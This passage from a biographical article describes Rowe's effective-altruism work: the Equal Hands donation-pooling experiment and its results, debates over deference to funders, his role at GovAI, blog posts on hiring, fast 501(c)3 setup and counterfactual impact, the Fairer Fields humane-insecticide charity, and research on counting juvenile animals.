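| Catastrophic risks | $300 | $325.00 |
| Global health | $100 | $216.67 |
| Animal welfare | $250 | $108.33 |

B and C give to their favourite causes. A makes up the difference, giving $275 to catastrophic risks, $108.33 to animal welfare and $116.67 to global health, which A did not vote for.

Each vote is therefore worth the average pledge. In October 2024, the first month, 20 donors pledged $4,430, so each vote was worth $221.50. Someone who gave $25 directed almost nine times their own donation, while someone who gave $1,000 directed less than a quarter of theirs. Grilo suggested that the scheme would need a big donor to attract small ones. Rowe agreed that large donors would add the most value and had the least reason to join.

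Eighteen of the 20 people who made pledges kept them, and backers covered the missing $75. After two months, Equal Hands (2024) reported that 22 people had given $7,495.01. The last column compares the results with what would have happened if each donor had followed their own votes.

| Cause | Received | Change due to pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare | $3,133.35 | −$1,662.15 |
| Catastrophic risks | $2,093.91 | +$1,520.16 |
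| Global health | $1,694.85 | −$54.15 |
| EA community building | $319.38 | +$179.63 |
| Climate change | $253.52 | +$16.52 |

Pooling cut animal welfare's share from 64% to 42%. Rowe said this was because supporters of animal welfare tended to pledge large sums, while more of those worried about catastrophic risks signed up, often for the minimum. The comparison is rough, because some people who gave $25 may have given nothing if it hadn't come with control over $200 of other people's money.

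Rowe spent about 45 minutes a month running it. By 7 December, 12 donors had pledged $2,915 for the third round, with nine days left to join. Rowe does not appear to have published results for the later rounds.

The most detailed criticism came from a commenter called Larks, who liked the experiment but thought the case for it weak. Larks argued that an expert with unusual knowledge can already influence a great deal of money by writing an article, advising a rich donor or managing a fund, but gets only one vote under Equal Hands. Larks also found it bizarre to doubt that wealth is correlated with accurate views about the world, since education and good judgement help people get rich, and most of EA's big donors had succeeded in business or investment.

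In reply, Rowe went through the 15 or so donors of more than $1 million he had dealt with. About a third had inherited their wealth or had a family business, roughly 40% had mostly earned it, and 20% had worked hard but also been extremely lucky. The best judges he knew were mid-level staff at EA organisations, who have good contacts but no power that would lead others to flatter them. His tally is from memory and covers how the donors became rich, not how well they choose charities.

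Another commenter, Jason, had a better answer. He argued that even if richer people judge somewhat better, someone earning $6 million a year is unlikely to be 100 times wiser than someone earning $60,000. The richest donors already decide where most of the money goes, so he thought it made sense to weigh views equally in the small part that others control. He added that an expert can influence a rich donor only if the donor recognises the expertise. These points don't fully answer an objection from Julia Wise, a longtime member of the movement, who was happy to pool judgement with people whose strengths she knew but much less keen to do so with strangers.

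### "On deference to funders"

Equal Hands dealt with the money that funders control, while *On deference to funders* (2025) is about their influence over what other people think. Rowe drafted the post in November 2023 and published it unfinished in March 2025, warning that he had very low confidence in it.

In Rowe's experience, charities outside EA treat a funder as a useful outsider and give little weight to its opinions about their work. In EA, he had seen an organisation change its strategy because of perhaps three sentences of feedback, without even a phone call. Twice, leaders had told him that they didn't fully understand a funder's argument but had moved heavily towards it because the funder had thought about the subject a lot. He left out the names to protect confidences, so readers cannot check the stories.

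Rowe accepted that funders can compare many projects and are less biased than the people running them. His main argument was that they hear too little bad news. A charity that depends on one foundation might have to close after one bad meeting, so it has reason to play down its failures. It also keeps quiet about other groups' failures to avoid seeming to undermine a competitor. As an example, he said he understood that many senior staff in animal welfare knew of persistent sexual harassment by certain people for several years before major funders did. He also thought that Open Philanthropy's priorities differed from the movement's more than people assumed, and that few grantmakers had done the work they were judging. By his count, only about one and a half of the six managers of EA's Animal Welfare Fund had direct experience of it.

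Ozzie Gooen replied that much of this could come from power rather than respect. A charity that relies on one funder may be sensible to do what the funder likes, whatever its staff believe. Jason then improved on Rowe's argument by distinguishing changing what you do to please a funder, which may be necessary, from changing what you believe. People who work on a project for the money easily persuade themselves that it is important. A large funder's opinion already determines which projects go ahead and get talked about, so anyone who also defers to it when forming their own view counts it twice.

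This would let a charity accept a funder's terms while keeping an honest internal record of its reasons. It doesn't account for all of Rowe's evidence, because the two leaders who adopted arguments they hadn't fully grasped were describing their beliefs. Nick Laing, who runs a charity funded mostly from outside EA, found the stories hard to believe. But he knew of a similar failing elsewhere, which he called "chasing the money", where large charities launch programmes they have no expertise in because grants are available. The problem may be less specific to EA than Rowe thought.

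Rowe listed his remedies, including more funders and better evaluators, only as headings. In the comments he added that EA makes things worse by giving social prestige to funders, who already have money, for example by inviting them to give keynote speeches.

### The end of the firm

Rowe gives the consultancy's dates as 2024 to 2025. It was still recruiting for EA UK in June 2025, and if his work for CLR went through the firm, the firm may have lasted until the end of the year. He has given no public reason for closing it. He kept the name for a blog about running nonprofits.

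## GovAI and Fairer Fields, 2025 to 2026

By November 2025 Rowe was director of operations at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that studies how governments and companies should manage advanced AI and trains people to work on the subject. According to GovAI, he led its operations and other internal functions. GovAI is an American charity with a British subsidiary, so its director of operations has to deal with tax, employment and company law in two countries. Rowe has not given exact dates for the job, but by May 2026 he was running Fairer Fields. If he started at GovAI when his consultancy wound down, some time after June 2025, he held the job for less than a year.

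Rowe is also treasurer and a board director of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank that Rethink Priorities had sponsored. A treasurer oversees the budget and accounts and has no special say in the research.

Rowe touched on AI risk in July 2025, in a short post about expected value, the average of all possible outcomes weighted by their probability. He imagined an action with ten equally likely results. Six make the world worse by one unit, three change nothing and one improves it by seven. The expected value is (−6 + 0 + 7) / 10, or +0.1, so the action looks worthwhile even though it will probably do harm. He suspected that a lot of work on AI risk is like this. A research project might well speed up AI a little, which he counted as a small harm, but have a tiny chance of making it much safer.

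Brad West replied that the danger shrinks when many people take independent gambles, because the few large successes outweigh the failures. Jason, who had also debated Equal Hands, doubted that EA projects are independent, since the same few funders approve so many of them. Rowe added that a small movement may never make enough bets for its results to approach the average. With his numbers, if ten people each took the gamble independently, there would still be a 35% chance that none of them got the good result. He wanted people to state the chance of harm alongside the average, but he wasn't telling them to refuse such gambles.

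### The Good Structures blog

Rowe kept writing about nonprofits on the Good Structures blog, and in November 2025 he copied three of its posts to the EA Forum. In *Recruitment is extremely important and impactful*, Rowe (2025) drew on several dozen hiring rounds he had helped run for about 15 organisations. Leadership and recruitment roles were the two kinds that had consistently failed to attract strong candidates. A good recruiter has to keep track of thousands of applications, find better ways to judge people from little evidence, and know the field well enough to interpret a CV. Most applicants were good only at keeping track of applications. The few who could do all three tended to move into research or management, which have more status.

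Two years earlier, Rowe had said that the final choice for junior jobs often felt arbitrary. He now called hiring the second most consequential decision an organisation makes, after choosing what to work on. Both can be true if selection tests are poor, and Rowe noted that even the best methods are only moderately correlated with later performance. A correlation of 0.5, for example, would account for only a quarter of the variation in performance. That is enough to weed out weak applicants but not to identify the best one, and Rowe believes that the best are far better than the rest. He wanted organisations to follow up on the people they had rejected and to check whether applicants' scores had predicted how well new staff did.

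A staff member at Animal Charity Evaluators replied that the charity could not afford this and hired too few people to learn much from the results. The staff member suggested a shared recruiter who would collect data from many charities, and Rowe agreed that this could work. Pooling would produce bigger samples, but they would be useful only if the charities scored candidates for similar jobs in similar ways. Rowe also found it fairly convincing that the problem may be too hard, since large companies have strong reasons to solve it and he suspected that they struggle too.

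The second post, *How to start a 501(c)3 nonprofit as quickly as possible* (Rowe, 2025), explained how to set up an American charity in about 40 days. A charity with 501(c)3 status is exempt from federal income tax, and its donors can deduct their gifts. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) usually takes more than six months to grant the status, but may act faster if the charity would otherwise lose a grant. Rowe therefore advised founders to start by finding a donor who will cover 10% to 50% of the first year's budget only if the status arrives by a certain date. They can then incorporate in Delaware in two days and get a tax number online in five minutes. Getting the number through an agent often takes weeks.

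Rowe's most useful advice was to fax the request for a faster review as well as ticking the box on the form, then phone a week or two later. As he understands it, ticking the box alone leaves the form in the same long queue as other applications, but someone at the IRS will notice a fax and pull the application out. While they wait, founders can open a bank account and set up payroll. In his experience, about 60% of these requests succeed by the date the charity asked for, and the rest still take less time than normal. The 40 days exclude the search for a donor, which Rowe jokingly listed as taking infinite days. The method is therefore most useful to people who already know a funder, an advantage he had criticised in 2022.

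In *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less than the counterfactual*, Rowe (2025) argued that people who influence how others give, such as charity evaluators and donors' advisers, should take credit only for the good the money did beyond what it would have done without them. If an adviser moves *D* dollars from a project that does *b* units of good per dollar to one that does *a*, the gain is *D* × (*a* − *b*).

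Suppose one adviser persuades a big EA donor to move $1 million from a charity that does 95 units of good per dollar to one that does 105. Another persuades an ordinary foundation to move $1 million from a useless project to one that does 10 units per dollar. Each adviser has added 10 million units of good, even though the foundation's new project does far less good per dollar than the charity the EA donor dropped.

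As a real example, Rowe described a New York City foundation that had paid for a programme on wild animal welfare, though it seems to fund mostly arts and culture. He said he had complicated conflicts of interest in the case. Readers on the EA Forum asked whether a city was the right place for the programme, since far more wild animals live elsewhere. Rowe shared some of their doubts, but thought the programme should be compared with what a foundation restricted to New York would otherwise have funded, such as community gardens.

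His formula leaves out how hard each donor is to persuade. If the first adviser has a one in two chance of success and the second has one in twenty, their expected gains are 5 million and 500,000 units. Caroline Mills, who had worked in fundraising for a decade, replied that people outside EA give for complicated personal reasons and rarely take up a cause that doesn't already interest them. Rowe strongly agreed that such donors are hard to persuade.

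He had raised other objections himself. The best charities may differ enormously, and moving the $1 million from one that does 100 units of good per dollar to one that does 200 would gain 100 million units. Talented staff also have alternatives, so a good researcher who takes a mediocre project because a foundation will fund it may be giving up better work. Rowe thought this objection fairly strong, and suggested that his argument applied mostly to advisers and evaluators. In the comments he said that Animal Charity Evaluators does more good by bringing in new donors than by making its evaluations perfectly rigorous.

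### Fairer Fields

Fairer Fields is a nonprofit in Washington, DC, that aims to make agriculture more humane. It says it brings farmers, companies and researchers together to develop practices that are better for animals, keep farms productive and respect farmers' freedom to make their own decisions. It then helps producers and agricultural companies adopt them. Rowe introduces himself as its CEO rather than its founder.

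The organisation concentrates on crops, and its first aim is to develop more humane insecticides and alternatives to them. In a job advertisement, Fairer Fields described itself as new and said it was also looking for ways to help animals and people affected by pollination services, mechanised harvesting and biological control, which uses pests' natural enemies against them. It wanted a researcher to study insecticides and insect anaesthetics and coordinate academic work. According to the listing on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, the researcher would also manage grants and contracts, so Fairer Fields probably pays outside scientists for at least some of its experiments.

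Rowe had wanted to do something like this for years. In October 2024 he said he could probably have the most impact by starting an insecticide charity or a similar project for wild animals. He said he wasn't doing so partly because a reasonable salary for the work would be at least $30,000 to $40,000 below what he would consider. Michael St Jules, another EA Forum user, replied that if higher pay doubled such a charity's costs, it would still be half as cost-effective, which was much better than nobody starting it. Rowe thought two to five years of laboratory and field research might produce a great intervention.

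The research has to establish how much suffering a change of insecticide would spare each insect, a question that Wild Animal Initiative's 2019 project could not answer. In *Cost-effectiveness of paying farmers to use more humane pesticides*, Grilo (2025) relied on Rowe's guess that replacing Bt toxins or growth regulators with faster-acting organophosphates would spare each insect one to two days of suffering. Grilo took the midpoint and halved it to allow for harm to other insects, which left 0.75 days. He estimated that each dollar would help 5.74 million insects, preventing about 4.3 million insect-days of suffering. He warned that his final cost-effectiveness estimate could easily be wrong by a few orders of magnitude, and the halving was pure speculation. Katrina Loewy pointed out in the comments that pesticides also cause widespread, painful, non-fatal injuries to other wildlife.

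Organophosphates are toxic to the human nervous system as well as the insect one, and regulators have restricted several of them for that reason. This is another drawback for an organisation that also wants to help people. A product that numbed insects with an anaesthetic before killing them might avoid the choice between a slow death and a more toxic chemical.

Alternatives to insecticides raise a different problem, because they may change how many insects there are. *Humane pesticides are massively morally urgent*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues for less painful products partly because it is unclear whether pesticides increase or decrease insect suffering overall. A reader proposed gene drives instead. Scientists would release insects with a gene that makes females infertile and copies itself into nearly all offspring, so that the population gradually shrinks. In 2024, Rowe had listed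 genetic pest control among the most promising options. But a gene drive that spread through a wild species would be very hard to reverse, and in his post on expected value he criticised people who would make major, irreversible cuts to a population because they think there is a 52% chance that its members' lives are bad.

### Counting the young

Fairer Fields says that agriculture affects quadrillions of animals every year. Wild Animal Initiative's rough estimate for insecticides on American farmland would be enough to support this. In July 2026, Rowe and Mal Graham argued in *Counting animals* that advocates often make a mistake with numbers of this kind, comparing species by population without noticing that most published estimates include only adults. Ecologists count breeding animals because those determine whether a species survives, but most animals die young.

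Their main example is a widely cited estimate of 50.5 billion wild birds. About 28 billion are passerines, the order that includes sparrows and other songbirds. Half of adult passerines die each year, so 14 billion young birds must replace them to keep the population steady. Only 55% of hatchlings leave the nest and only 20% of those survive their first year, so 11% reach adulthood. This means about 127 billion must hatch each year, and most of them die young. For all birds, Rowe and Graham estimated 165 billion deaths a year, compared with 20 billion when counting only adults.

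They then compared five groups of animals, each with 500 million adults, using models that the AI system Claude helped them develop.

| Animal | Deaths per year | Days lived per year, all ages |
|---|---|---|
| Passerine birds | 1.8 billion | 0.37 trillion |
| Pacific salmon | 14 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Grasshoppers | 12.5 billion | 0.26 trillion |
| Florida harvester ants | 2 billion | 0.25 trillion |
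| Aphids | 400 billion | 1.8 trillion |

Aphids, which are common crop pests, die 200 times as often as ants for the same number of adults. An adult aphid lives about 18 days, so some 10 billion adults pass through the population in a year, and each has around 40 young. An intervention that makes death less painful would therefore do far more for aphids than for ants, if it reached the same number of adults and the two could suffer equally. One that improves their whole lives would do only about seven times as much for aphids as for ants.

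The second ratio depends heavily on Rowe and Graham's assumption that aphids that die before adulthood live four days on average. These young account for more than four-fifths of the aphid days, and if they live only one day, the aphids' advantage over ants falls to about two and a half to one. A commenter called hillz objected that two populations of the same size must, by definition, live the same number of days. That is correct if the population includes the young, and Grilo suggested that Rowe and Graham say "adult population" in the passages that caused the confusion. This change would not affect their warning about estimates that leave out the young.

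### Defending welfare reforms

Rowe also joined a 2026 debate on the EA Forum about how to help farmed animals. Some critics were unhappy that new donors' money would go to welfare reforms, such as ending cages for hens, which make farming less cruel without abolishing it. They blamed EA's preference for these reforms on utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being. They favoured deontology, which judges actions by duties and rights.

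Rowe replied that utilitarians have no special attachment to reforms. Peter Singer, the best-known utilitarian writer on animals, supports animal liberation, and Rowe thought other utilitarians would back more radical methods if they expected those methods to be cost-effective. They chose reforms because reforms had a strong record. He added that many donors, including himself, hold utilitarian values independently of EA, so they would leave the movement if it adopted deontology. The new money was available partly because cage-free campaigns had shown donors that they could help animals on a large scale. Advocates don't control where donors give, so critics who wanted to redirect the money needed to persuade the donors.

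Rowe's argument about donors is hard to dispute as a description, but in making it he accepts the concentration of power he had often criticised. His argument from the record is weaker as a guide to new spending. Radical approaches have had less money to build a record, and a method that worked well may have used up its best opportunities. Rowe had made the second point himself in a 2024 post, where he wrote that corporate campaigns were no longer particularly effective and gave only a 15% chance that EA should focus on farmed vertebrates at all. According to Grilo, Rowe guessed that chicken campaigns without Open Philanthropy's support did no more good than burning the money. In the same 2024 post, though, he was 95% confident that the success of EA's reformers over the abolitionists had been good for animals.
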